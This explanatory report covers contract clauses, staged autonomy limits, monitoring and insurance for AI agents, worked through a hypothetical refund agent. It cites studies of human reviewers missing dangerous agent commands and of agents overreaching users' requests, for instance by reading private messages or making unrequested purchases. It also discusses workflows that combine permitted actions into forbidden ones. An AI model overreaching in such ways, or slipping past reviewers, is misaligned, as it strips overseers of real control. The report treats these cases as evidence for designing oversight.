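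The government may suspend use of the model at any time. GSA's June draft had allowed suspension until the supplier fixed performance problems, which could have led to arguments about whether a problem existed. An unconditional right is better for an agent that can lose money quickly, because the buyer can stop the agent as soon as it suspects a problem and investigate afterwards.

### What Europe's model clauses leave blank

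The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) give public bodies a ready-made schedule to attach to a contract. The clauses largely follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but they are voluntary and don't represent an official Commission position.

Article 7 of the clauses requires a design that allows the system to be "effectively overseen by natural persons" for as long as the buyer uses it. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", as in Article 14 of the AI Act. Before delivery, the supplier must ensure that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much and interpret its output correctly. These people must also be able to override a result, choose "in any particular situation, not to use the AI System", and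 halt the system safely with a stop button or similar means.

These provisions let a person step in but don't specify when a person must. That requirement belongs in Annex F, where the buyer describes specific oversight measures. The annex is blank in the template, and the paragraph that makes it binding is optional. If a public body signs the clauses without filling in Annex F, its contract requires a way to stop the system but no human approval before the system acts. Annex G, for the required level of accuracy, is also blank.

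The testing rules are more useful to a buyer who wants a trust-based limit. Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, and must do so in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. For the refund agent, Annex G could require the supplier to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on refunds above $1,000 is at most 0.1%, and Annex F could set the $5,000 threshold that depends on that bound.

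The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The buyer pays the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs. The system must keep automatic logs, but the buyer's right to read them in real time is optional. The buyer of an agent that pays out money needs that right, because a yearly audit would find fraud long after the money had gone.

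The European Commission (2025) published a lighter set of clauses for systems that are not high-risk. According to Oregon State Bar's *A resource map*, the lighter set has the same framework for human oversight as the high-risk set but no section on audits. It also requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions and to cooperate when the buyer assesses the system's impact on fundamental rights, both of which are optional in the high-risk set. If a public body bought an ordinary refund agent, the lighter set would probably apply, so the buyer would have to add its own right to audit.

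### Canada's rule about who makes the final decision

Canada's federal government bases the amount of human involvement in an automated decision on how seriously the decision could affect people. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since amended, a department fills in a questionnaire about a planned system, and the score places the system on one of four levels. The levels run from I, for decisions whose effects are small, brief and easy to reverse, to IV, for decisions whose effects are very serious and irreversible.

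The directive allows systems at levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement, but requires a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. It makes no exception for systems with low error rates, so the requirement applies to a level III system whether it makes one mistake in ten decisions or one in a million.

A department that scores well on questions about safeguards such as consultation and data quality gets a 15% reduction in its impact score. A system with a score of 55% would fall to about 47%, moving from level III to level II, where a human decision is no longer needed. However, the reduction is given for good preparation and doesn't grow as the system's record improves. It also doesn't change the level of a system well inside level III.

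For a supplier, then, the directive works like a fixed legal limit. A department that wants help with level III decisions can buy a tool that makes recommendations but not one that decides, however well the tool performs in tests. The limit is less secure than a statute because the Treasury Board can change the directive without asking Parliament. A human must make the decision at level III even if humans are wrong more often than the tool, whereas an American agency in that position could ask for a waiver.

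### When the supplier asked for the limit

Buyers usually want tighter limits than suppliers do, but in early 2026 Anthropic wanted tighter limits than the Pentagon. It asked for assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

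Anthropic refused. The government designated it a supply-chain risk and removed it from GSA's schedule, a catalogue of suppliers with pre-negotiated terms, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. The government also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Anthropic made its two requests for different reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement in February 2026 that today's leading AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be important for national defence. That is a trust-based limit, which could be lifted with better evidence. He objected to mass surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values, and a more accurate model would not change that.

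The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. But he said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who could later change the limits on the military's use of AI than about what the military should do now.

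The military's rule allows more autonomy than Parnell's statement suggests. The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

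Directive 3000.09 also requires something like an operating envelope. A weapon must finish its attack within the time, area and other conditions its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator before continuing. The weapon must pass realistic tests, and changes to it require more testing.

A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not have given Anthropic what it wanted, because the law did not ban fully autonomous weapons and the department could rewrite its directive. But the Pentagon had reason to worry that a supplier might object during an operation, and Congress and voters can hold the government to account for its use of force in a way that they can't hold a company. A contract could have dealt with part of the dispute by naming the tests a weapon had to pass and the officials who would judge them, but it could not have settled the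 argument over surveillance.

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Next Web reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

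The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, since every company that updates its models can influence them. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally choose another supplier, but the government went much further. A supplier may hesitate to ask for a limit if it could lose more than the contract by asking.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required all GSA suppliers to give the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. By June GSA had pulled back from the sweeping licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still overrides the supplier's commercial terms where they conflict, so a supplier that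 wants a limit on autonomy should negotiate it openly instead of relying on its standard usage policy.

### What companies can borrow

Private buyers have no equivalent of M-25-22, and companies seldom publish how much their agents may spend. The closest thing to shared rules is the FSB's 2026 consultation on sound practices for AI in finance, but it left each firm to choose the value above which a person must approve a transaction.

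Many companies already have a schedule of how much each grade of employee may approve. The schedule is a good place to record the agent's limit and the manager who answers for it, but the amount should come from the agent's own test results, not from a clerk's limit. The agent should also have a daily total, which clerks don't need. A clerk who may approve $500 handles perhaps 50 refunds in a day, and colleagues will notice if something odd is going on. The agent handles 550, and a trick that works on one might work on all of them.

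The IAPP opinion article *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* says Europe's model clauses are fast becoming a source of best practice for private contracts. Oregon State Bar publishes the same claim in nearly the same words, so the two are hardly separate evidence. It also cautions that even the lighter clauses may be overkill in many cases. A company can reasonably keep the parts on testing, logs and the stop function and leave out most of the documentation requirements.

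If the buyer also wants a certificate, the contract should state the certificate's version and scope and require the supplier to report any lapse. Otherwise the certificate will prove only that the product had passed by the day of the sale.

### Who pays when the agent is wrong

Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the retailer pays $60,000 a year for its agent, such a cap would cover about 2% of the $2.7 million it could lose in a one-day fraud. The cap is reasonable, because no company could take on losses of that size for a $60,000 fee. But it leaves the retailer with nearly all the risk of a large failure, and so with a strong reason to limit what the agent can do.

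An indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses or claims, often protects buyers less than they expect. The supplier's indemnity in the European Commission's high-risk clauses covers other people's claims over intellectual property, data protection or equivalent rights. It would not cover a refund that the agent pays to a fraudster, because that is the buyer's own loss. To recover the money, the buyer would have to show that the supplier broke another term of the contract, and an occasional wrong refund may be within the error rate that both sides accepted.

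If the government ends an order because of the supplier's failings, GSA's final clause limits the supplier's liability for the cost of removing the system to 25% of the order, FedScoop reports. On a $400,000 order, the supplier would pay at most $100,000 for removing the agent, and this money would not cover any damage the agent did beforehand.

The supplier's share of the losses also changes the review threshold. Suppose it reimburses a share s of every wrong refund. A review then saves the retailer only the part it would have lost itself, so the threshold becomes:

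x = K ÷ (c · p · (1 − s)) = $5,000 ÷ (1 − s)

With no reimbursement, the threshold is $5,000. If the supplier paid half of each loss, the threshold would rise to $10,000, and at 90% it would be $50,000. If the supplier paid everything, reviewing refunds would save the retailer nothing, even though the agent would be no more reliable than before.

Full reimbursement is therefore a poor bargain even for a supplier that can afford it, unless the contract also requires the retailer to keep its approval step. But a very low cap on reimbursement gives the supplier less reason to prevent mistakes. It seems best to divide the losses according to who can prevent them. The retailer chose the $5,000 threshold, so it can bear the losses from the agent's ordinary mistakes below that amount. The supplier built the software that enforces the threshold, so it should pay if the software lets a larger refund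 through.

Limiting the daily total also helps keep losses within the supplier's $60,000 cap. If the agent can pay out no more than $40,000 a day, the cap covers one bad day but not two, so the retailer has to notice the first one quickly.

### A sample clause for the refund agent

The retailer could attach the following terms to its contract. They place every duty on the supplier or the retailer, because an AI agent can't be a party to a contract.

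1. *Scope.* The Supplier shall configure the Agent so that it can only read refund requests and order records, reply to customers, and pay refunds. A refund may not exceed the price of the order and must go to the original payment method.
2. *Approval.* The Supplier shall ensure that the Agent cannot pay a refund above $5,000 until a trained employee of the Retailer has seen the request and approved that payment. Refunds to one customer within 30 days count together.
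3. *Daily total.* The Supplier shall ensure that the Agent cannot pay more than $40,000 in refunds in a calendar day without an employee's approval. Software that the Agent cannot alter shall enforce this limit and the limit in paragraph 2.
4. *Records.* The Supplier shall log each request, tool call, payment and approval, with its time, amount and software version. The Retailer may read the log at any time, and the Supplier shall keep it for two years.
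5. *Changes.* The Supplier shall give 30 days' written notice before it changes the Agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions. The new version may not pay refunds until the Retailer has tested and accepted it. The Supplier may install an urgent security fix immediately if it informs the Retailer within 24 hours, and the limit in paragraph 2 is then $500 until the Retailer accepts the fixed version.
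6. *Suspension.* The Retailer may suspend the Agent or lower any limit at any time, without giving a reason. The Supplier shall provide a control that does this immediately.
7. *Losses.* The Supplier shall repay any loss from a payment that the Agent makes in breach of paragraphs 1 to 3. The general cap on liability does not apply to this duty.

The $5,000 limit depends on 3,000 clean trials on large refunds, so a retailer with less evidence should set a lower one. If the retailer's insurer requires approval above $500, the retailer should set the limit at $500, since a contract with the supplier can't loosen a condition in the insurance policy.

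The $40,000 covers a normal day's refunds and leaves $10,000 of the company's overall $50,000 budget for the agent that orders stock. Around Christmas the retailer might approve a higher total for a few weeks, which is safer than allowing it all year.

Suppliers are likely to object to paragraph 7, and the retailer may have to accept a separate, higher cap instead of unlimited liability. The retailer should resist a change to paragraph 6 that would allow suspension only after a proven fault. By the time it has proved that customers are using a trick, the agent may have paid most of them.

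The right to suspend the agent is of little use unless someone can take over its work. At three minutes each, 550 refund requests a day take more than 27 hours of staff time, or about a day's work for four clerks. If the retailer has let all its refund staff go, it will be reluctant to suspend the agent even if the contract clearly allows it.

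## Watching, raising and withdrawing the limit

The $5,000 limit in the refund agent's contract is based on trials that the retailer ran before signing. A year later, the supplier may have replaced the model, fraudsters may have found a weakness, and the employees who approve large payments may be checking them less carefully. The retailer needs a procedure for raising the limit as evidence of good performance comes in, and a faster one for lowering it.

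### Four stages

Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", a cautious way to expand the use of self-driving cars. It ties each stage of a deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance that the cars will get through the next stretch of driving without a failure. Safe driving raises the estimate, which justifies a larger stage. A refund agent could move through four stages in a similar way.

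| Stage | What the agent may do | What the retailer needs to see first | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Recommend a decision, which an employee carries out | Ordinary testing, and proof that the agent cannot reach the payment system | The retailer stops using it |
| Act after approval | Send a payment that an employee has approved | 300 clean results on real requests that employees decided without seeing its advice, and a test showing that the software blocks unapproved payments | Errors that push the failure bound above 1%, or any unapproved payment |
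| Act below a threshold | Pay alone up to a set amount and a daily total | A failure bound for refunds of that size, and a measured catch rate for the reviewers | Too many errors in rechecked payments, any payment outside the operating envelope, or a material change |
| Act within a wider envelope | Pay larger refunds or take on a new task | Fresh trials of the new amounts or task, and a rehearsal of suspending the agent | The same events, though the retailer may need to withdraw only the new permission |

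Moving the agent from drafting refunds to issuing them after approval adds risk, even though an employee still decides every refund. The agent now has access to the payment tool, and only software stops it from using the tool without approval. At the last stage, the retailer should loosen one limit at a time. If it raises the threshold and adds compensation for late deliveries in the same week, and errors then double, it won't know which change to reverse.

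Time in service is weak evidence for a high limit, because large refunds are rare. After a year without errors, the agent would have handled about 600 requests above $1,000, enough to support that threshold. Gathering enough evidence for a $5,000 threshold from live requests alone would take five years, so the retailer has to keep testing the agent as well as monitoring it. If the law requires a person to make a decision, the agent stays in the first two stages regardless of its record.

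### When to step back

A single wrong refund shouldn't end the agent's autonomy. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the agent makes about four mistakes a week, so such a strict rule would keep it at the approval stage forever. The retailer needs a trigger that chance alone rarely sets off. Suppose employees recheck 50 random payments a day, or 350 a week. If the failure rate is still 0.1%, they will find three or more errors in only about one week in 180. Finding three or more in a week is therefore a good reason to return to approvals while somebody investigates.

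If the failure rate rose to 0.5%, this alarm would take about four weeks on average to go off. By then the agent would have paid about 77 wrong refunds, worth about $4,600. The retailer can accept that loss and relies on the threshold and the daily total to limit larger ones.

A single payment outside the envelope is enough to justify withdrawing the limit. If the agent sends $7,000 without approval, the software that enforces the limit has failed, and the retailer can no longer trust the other limits it enforces. Near misses should count too. AIUC defines a near miss as an event that could reasonably have become an incident but didn't, for instance because a control worked. If the agent tries to send $9,000 and the software blocks it, the retailer loses no money, but the attempt is still evidence about the agent's judgement.

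Software can withdraw some autonomy without anyone having to notice a problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example from the company's coding agent. In auto mode, an automated check decides whether each action may go ahead. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

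It makes sense to lower limits faster than they are raised. An unnecessary reduction takes some staff time, while a delay in lowering the limit during a fraud could cost the full daily total of $40,000.

### What counts as a material change

AIUC calls a change material if it could reasonably alter the risk or the approved operating envelope, weaken a control, or undermine an earlier assessment. The table groups most of the triggers AIUC lists, with illustrative examples and retests for the refund agent.

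| Trigger | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version, provider or safety settings | The supplier installs a new model | Everything |
| Instructions, guardrails or information sources | The returns policy changes | All stored requests, with new ones on the changed policy |
| Tools and connected systems | The agent can now email couriers | Attacks that use the new tool |
| Permissions, transaction authority or approval thresholds | The limit rises from $500 to $1,000 | Refunds between $500 and $1,000 |
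| Memory, delegation or work with other agents | The agent starts to remember past customers | Long conversations and planted falsehoods |
| Monitoring or human oversight | Half the reviewers leave | The remaining reviewers |
| Scale, geography, customers or intended use | The retailer opens in Germany | German requests, and the law |
| Incidents, near misses, new threats or worse performance | A trick spreads online | The trick and variations on it |

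The supplier causes only some of these changes. The retailer causes one when it raises the limit, and another occurs when a trick spreads online, without anyone modifying the system.

AIUC earns money from assessments, so it benefits from a long list of reasons to reassess, but it generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one when the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. That is hard to show for a language model, because a new sentence about late deliveries might also change how the agent treats broken parcels. The retailer can deal with this by rerunning all its stored requests after every change, which is cheap, and limiting the expensive red teaming to the parts most likely to be affected.

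*Recursive Governance* (2026) is stricter about new models. It would suspend an agent as soon as the model's provider releases a new version, and reinstate it only after fresh validation. The reason given is that a company's ordinary change control tracks what the company does, so it would miss a provider's release. The gap is real, but suspending the refund agent seems excessive. The retailer could instead return it to drafting, where the new version can build up a record on real requests without paying anyone.

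### How much of the old record survives an update

New models are usually better on average, but they can still fail on cases that their predecessors got right, so the old limit may not be safe to carry over. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these failures "negative flips". In one of their examples, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one named the howler monkey. They looked for signals, such as low confidence, that would predict these failures, and found none that worked best across tasks and updates. They tested small open-weight models, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

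The size of the problem depends on how a company uses the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether search results are relevant. Moving from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 produced a regression rate of 4.8% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. The retailer can therefore learn little about its own agent from a supplier's statement that the new model is better.

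Even if a retailer is certain that the new version of its agent is no worse, it can't safely reuse the old version's record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved this for safety-critical software in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Suppose the retailer had thought it equally likely that the old agent failed once in 10,000 requests or once in 10. The update leaves the agent unchanged if it was the good one, and improves it to one failure in 1,000 if it was the bad one. The new agent then passes 100 trials. If the retailer starts from its beliefs about the old agent, the trials almost rule out the bad one, and it expects about one failure in 10,000. But the update has removed the possibility of an agent bad enough for 100 trials to catch, and an agent that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass them almost as often as one that fails once in 10,000.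 The right estimate is about one in 1,900, more than five times as high.

The old record can still reduce the amount of new testing needed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In their example, a self-driving car with a clean winter record moves to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. At that rate, the refund agent's 3,000 old trials would replace about 360 new ones, and probably fewer, because the benefit levels off as the old record grows. The example changes the season but not the software, and the paper leaves software updates for future work, so 360 is only a rough guide.

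After an update, the retailer should expect to repeat most of the testing. It can save some labour by running both versions on the same stored requests. If their outputs differ on 40 out of 3,000, employees can start with those 40 and should pay special attention to large refunds that only the old version got right. The file should also state what the evidence covers. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that any claim of reliability name the version, the conditions of use and the changes that would require a new assessment.

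### Do people check what they approve?

Three of the four stages depend on employees who approve payments. All the calculations so far assume that these employees catch 80% of the agent's errors, which experiments suggest is optimistic.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Adding the testers' catches would have raised the total by only six, to 943.

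Anthropic was about to make the automated check the default for many customers, so it had a reason to want this result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But in real use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of such requests, which is consistent with the result. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree about, but people may well think harder about one large question than about a hundred small ones.

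People without technical training also approve many actions that go beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to allow or deny every action still allowed 40.3% of the excessive ones.

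Another group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. This group blocked even less, because it chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Participants felt in control under every arrangement, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that review works. Some approvals may have been reasonable, though, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants did.

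How well reviewers catch bad requests depends heavily on what they see. An employee who reads only "refund $400 to J. Smith" can't tell that the evidence for the refund, a photograph of a broken lamp, came from another customer's claim. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Volunteers approved 55% of these bad requests when they saw an ordinary approval prompt, and 32.5% when they saw a full log of what the agent had done. They approved 24.2% when the screen also connected the relevant steps and showed their combined result.

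Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance. The better screens also took longer to read, with a median of 33 seconds for the best one against 16 for the ordinary prompt, and volunteers using them rejected slightly more good requests. Half the requests were bad, so the volunteers were probably more alert than an employee who meets one mistake in a thousand.

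This over-reliance is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They corrected its mistakes less often when correcting took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. So if the retailer's employees can approve with one click but must write a reason to reject, they will approve more mistakes.

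Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on realistic tasks, while the studies that found the bias often used online workers who had no stake in the answer. The retailer's experienced staff may therefore do much better than Anthropic's testers, but the retailer would have to measure their performance to know.

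### How trust grows with use

Limits also loosen without anyone deciding that they should. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied use of the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing familiarity with the agent was part of the cause.

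Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although many interruptions had little to do with safety. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study covers one company's product, used mostly for software work.

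Watching an agent and stepping in works when somebody is at the screen and can undo the damage. A refund agent makes its payment in a second, which leaves no time to step in. None of these users had calculated a failure bound. They had used the agent for a while and nothing terrible had happened. A retailer can gradually raise its limit from $500 to $5,000 in the same way, without running any trials.

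Suppliers can also change the limit. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, but initially left the change optional for large organisations. Under AIUC's list, a company whose staff use the tool should treat this as a material change, even if the automated check is better than the people it replaces.

An automated check may well be better and is certainly cheaper. If checking a refund cost one cent and caught 89% of errors, the cost rule would justify checking every refund above about $11. However, the 89% figure comes from checks of dangerous computer commands, not refunds, and a check built on the same model as the agent may be fooled by the same false claims.

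### Testing the reviewers

Planted errors help an underwriter interpret a low override rate, and they also let the retailer measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. The retailer might copy 200 past mistakes and frauds, change the names, and mix them into the requests that employees review. The payment system must cancel any of these planted requests that employees approve. In fairness, the retailer should tell employees that it runs these tests, but not when.

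The best time to plant errors is before the agent acts alone, while employees still review every request. Planting 200 errors among 50,000 requests over three months comes to one in 250. That is higher than the agent's own error rate of one in 1,000, but low enough that employees won't be constantly alert. Once the threshold is $5,000, employees will see so few requests that 200 planted ones would swamp the real ones.

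Suppose employees catch 120 of the 200. Their catch rate, c, is then 0.6 instead of the assumed 0.8 (with 200 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%). The retailer puts the new figure into the formula for the review threshold:

x = $4 ÷ (0.6 × 0.001) ≈ $6,700

The retailer has discovered that its safeguard is weaker than it thought, and the formula now gives a higher limit on what the agent can pay without approval. The arithmetic is right, because reviewing a $6,000 refund used to save $4.80 on average and now saves $3.60, less than the $4 the review costs.

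But total risk has grown. When employees reviewed the $6,000 refund and caught 80% of errors, the average remaining loss was $1.20. Now nobody reviews it, and the average loss is $6. A $10,000 refund still gets a review, but the average remaining loss has risen from $2 to $4. With reviewers as poor as Anthropic's testers, the threshold would be about $29,000, which is more than any refund the retailer pays, so no refunds would be reviewed under the formula.

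The result also holds only if a review still costs $4. Employees who catch less may be spending less time on each one. If each review now took half as long, it would cost $2 and the threshold would fall to about $3,300. The retailer should therefore measure review time as well as the catch rate.

### A cap beside the cost rule

The cost rule doesn't account for how much the retailer can afford to lose, so it also needs an absolute cap on any payment the agent makes alone. The retailer might set the cap at $5,000 because it could absorb a few losses of that size in a bad week. The agent's limit is then the lower of the cap and the formula's result. The formula lowers this limit if the agent gets worse, and the cap keeps it from rising past $5,000 if the reviewers get worse. The daily total still limits the sum of many smaller payments.

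It is better to treat a falling catch rate as a fault to repair. The retailer could show reviewers the order history and the customer's other claims, make rejecting a request as easy as approving it, or give each person fewer requests at a time. It could also require two people to approve each request. If each caught 60% of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 84%, but a convincing photograph will probably fool both.

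### Warning signs

Planted errors give a measurement every few months. Between tests, the retailer can watch figures that its software already records.

| Sign | What it may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees approve nearly everything | The agent is very accurate, or nobody is reading | Plant errors |
| Reviews take a few seconds | Employees approve without opening the order | Compare with the time needed to read the file |
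| Employees override the agent more often | The agent has got worse, the requests have changed, or reviewers have become stricter | Check the version, then have employees decide a sample without its advice |
| Requests for approval dry up | Someone has changed a setting, or customers are splitting their claims | Send a test refund above the limit, and add up payments by customer |
| The agent does work outside its envelope | Staff have found a new use for it, or an attacker has | Block the new use until somebody has tested it |

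None of these signs is conclusive on its own. A review of a few seconds may be enough for a $20 refund on a parcel that the courier has already reported lost. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the organised evidence decided faster than those who read the full log, and did no worse. A sudden change usually deserves more attention than a high or low figure. If the median review falls from 40 seconds to eight in the month after a round of redundancies, the drop is large enough for the retailer to look into without a statistical test.

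An insurer normally sees none of this until renewal. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating performance tests or red teaming about every quarter and the full audit every year, with time for the policyholder to fix problems before its terms change. They would eventually like model providers to give insurers usage data, including which model version a customer runs, whether its approval steps are working, and whether a customer-service agent has started to give financial advice. With such data, an insurer could raise the refund agent's limit partway through the policy year instead of at renewal. The insurer could also use the data to dispute a claim, so before agreeing to share it, the retailer should make sure the policy states how the insurer may use it.

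## Whether insurers and buyers make AI use safer

Insurance can make a company less careful. If an insurer will repay most of what the refund agent loses, the retailer has less reason to spend $4 on checking a refund. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer makes AI use safer only if its conditions, prices and advice prevent more harm than the cover encourages. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works at AIUC, calls this a net regulatory effect and measures it against what companies would do if they had no insurance and answered only to the market and the courts.

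### The case for insurers as regulators, and the reply

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can regulate safety better than governments do. In a condensed version published by the Cato Institute, they give two main reasons. An insurer learns from its customers' claims and loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas an agency does not pay for the accidents its rules fail to prevent. Insurers also compete, so one that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and win customers.

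One of their examples is Lojack, a transmitter that helps owners recover stolen cars. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, but buyers don't receive that benefit, so they buy fewer than would be best for everyone. An insurer that covers many of those other cars gains from the deterrence, and insurers often give a 20% discount to owners who install the device. An insurer of many refund agents would similarly gain if one retailer's report of a new trick protected the other retailers.

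Ben-Shahar and Logue also think it matters which insurer pays. A manufacturer's liability insurer can inspect the manufacturer's designs, but a customer's health insurer doesn't know which products she buys. By the same reasoning, the insurer of a company that builds or uses an agent is better placed to make it safer than the insurers of the people it harms.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this expects too much of insurers. According to Trout, they regard a deductible, which supporters count as a safety tool, as the absence of insurance. On that view, if the retailer guards against the first $10,000 of losses because it must pay them itself, its insurer deserves no credit for the precautions.

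They also think that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $6,000 on improving the retailer's checks, which cuts expected losses from $12,000 a year to $8,000. The insurer needs 18 months to recover its money, but after 12 months a rival that spent nothing can offer the retailer a policy priced on losses of $8,000. If the retailer switches, the first insurer loses $2,000. Trout cites supporting research, including a study of Swiss building insurance that found monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

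Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and sceptics agree that specialised insurers can do this well. The two sides disagree about how often it happens.

### Electricity, anaesthesia and nuclear power

American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electrical equipment was creating new fire hazards. Trout and colleagues describe how the laboratory's mark became a test of whether a product was insurable, and later part of the law. This gave manufacturers a strong reason to meet the standard. The number of fires the insurers prevented is hard to estimate because building methods and firefighting improved over the same decades.

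There is better data for anaesthesia. In the 1970s about one patient in 10,000 died, and malpractice premiums were rising. Insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to pool confidential claims to work out what had gone wrong, and turned the findings into recommended practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. By the 1990s the death rate had fallen to one in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen from 56% to 32%. Monitoring equipment also improved in this period, so insurers weren't responsible for all of the improvement, but the pooled claims helped doctors see what to change.

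Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a technology with few accidents to learn from. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on the findings. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, backed the institute and rewarded good results with lower premiums. Serious incidents then declined sharply, although federal regulators also tightened their rules after the accident.

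The insurers had also judged the danger well. They estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report at the time estimated one every 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude.

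Trout observes that nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals. A mutual's members keep the savings from the accidents they prevent, so a rival that undercuts it is less of a threat. Industry insiders also told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention, so a retailer with $250,000 of AI cover is unlikely to get a visit from an engineer.

Insurance has also made some activities more dangerous. Trout cites work by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes seems to increase pollution, while cover for catastrophes such as leaks from waste storage tanks seems to reduce it. This suggests that insurers may do more to control an agent that could bankrupt its owner than one that wastes $60 at a time.

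### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, and it resembles AI insurance more closely. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would spread good security practices. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that the market grew but security did not improve much as a result. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which can record that a company uses multi-factor authentication but miss the old accounts where nobody turned it on. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing.

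Insurers also struggled to learn from their claims. After a breach, the lawyers they supply may prefer not to record which safeguards were missing, because the victims could use the record in court. Liability insurance has this weakness in general, since an insurer can save money by making harm harder to prove. The problem applies less to the refund agent's own losses, because a $6,000 payment to a fraudster is a loss regardless of what is in the log.

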